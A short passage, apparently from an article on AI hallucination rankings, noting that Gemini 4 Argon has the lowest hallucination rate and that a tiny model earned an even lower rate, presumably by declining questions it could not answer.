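Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is below the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. A model can have a low rate even if it answers few questions correctly. In an earlier edition of the rankings, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, which presumably declined almost every question it couldn't answer.
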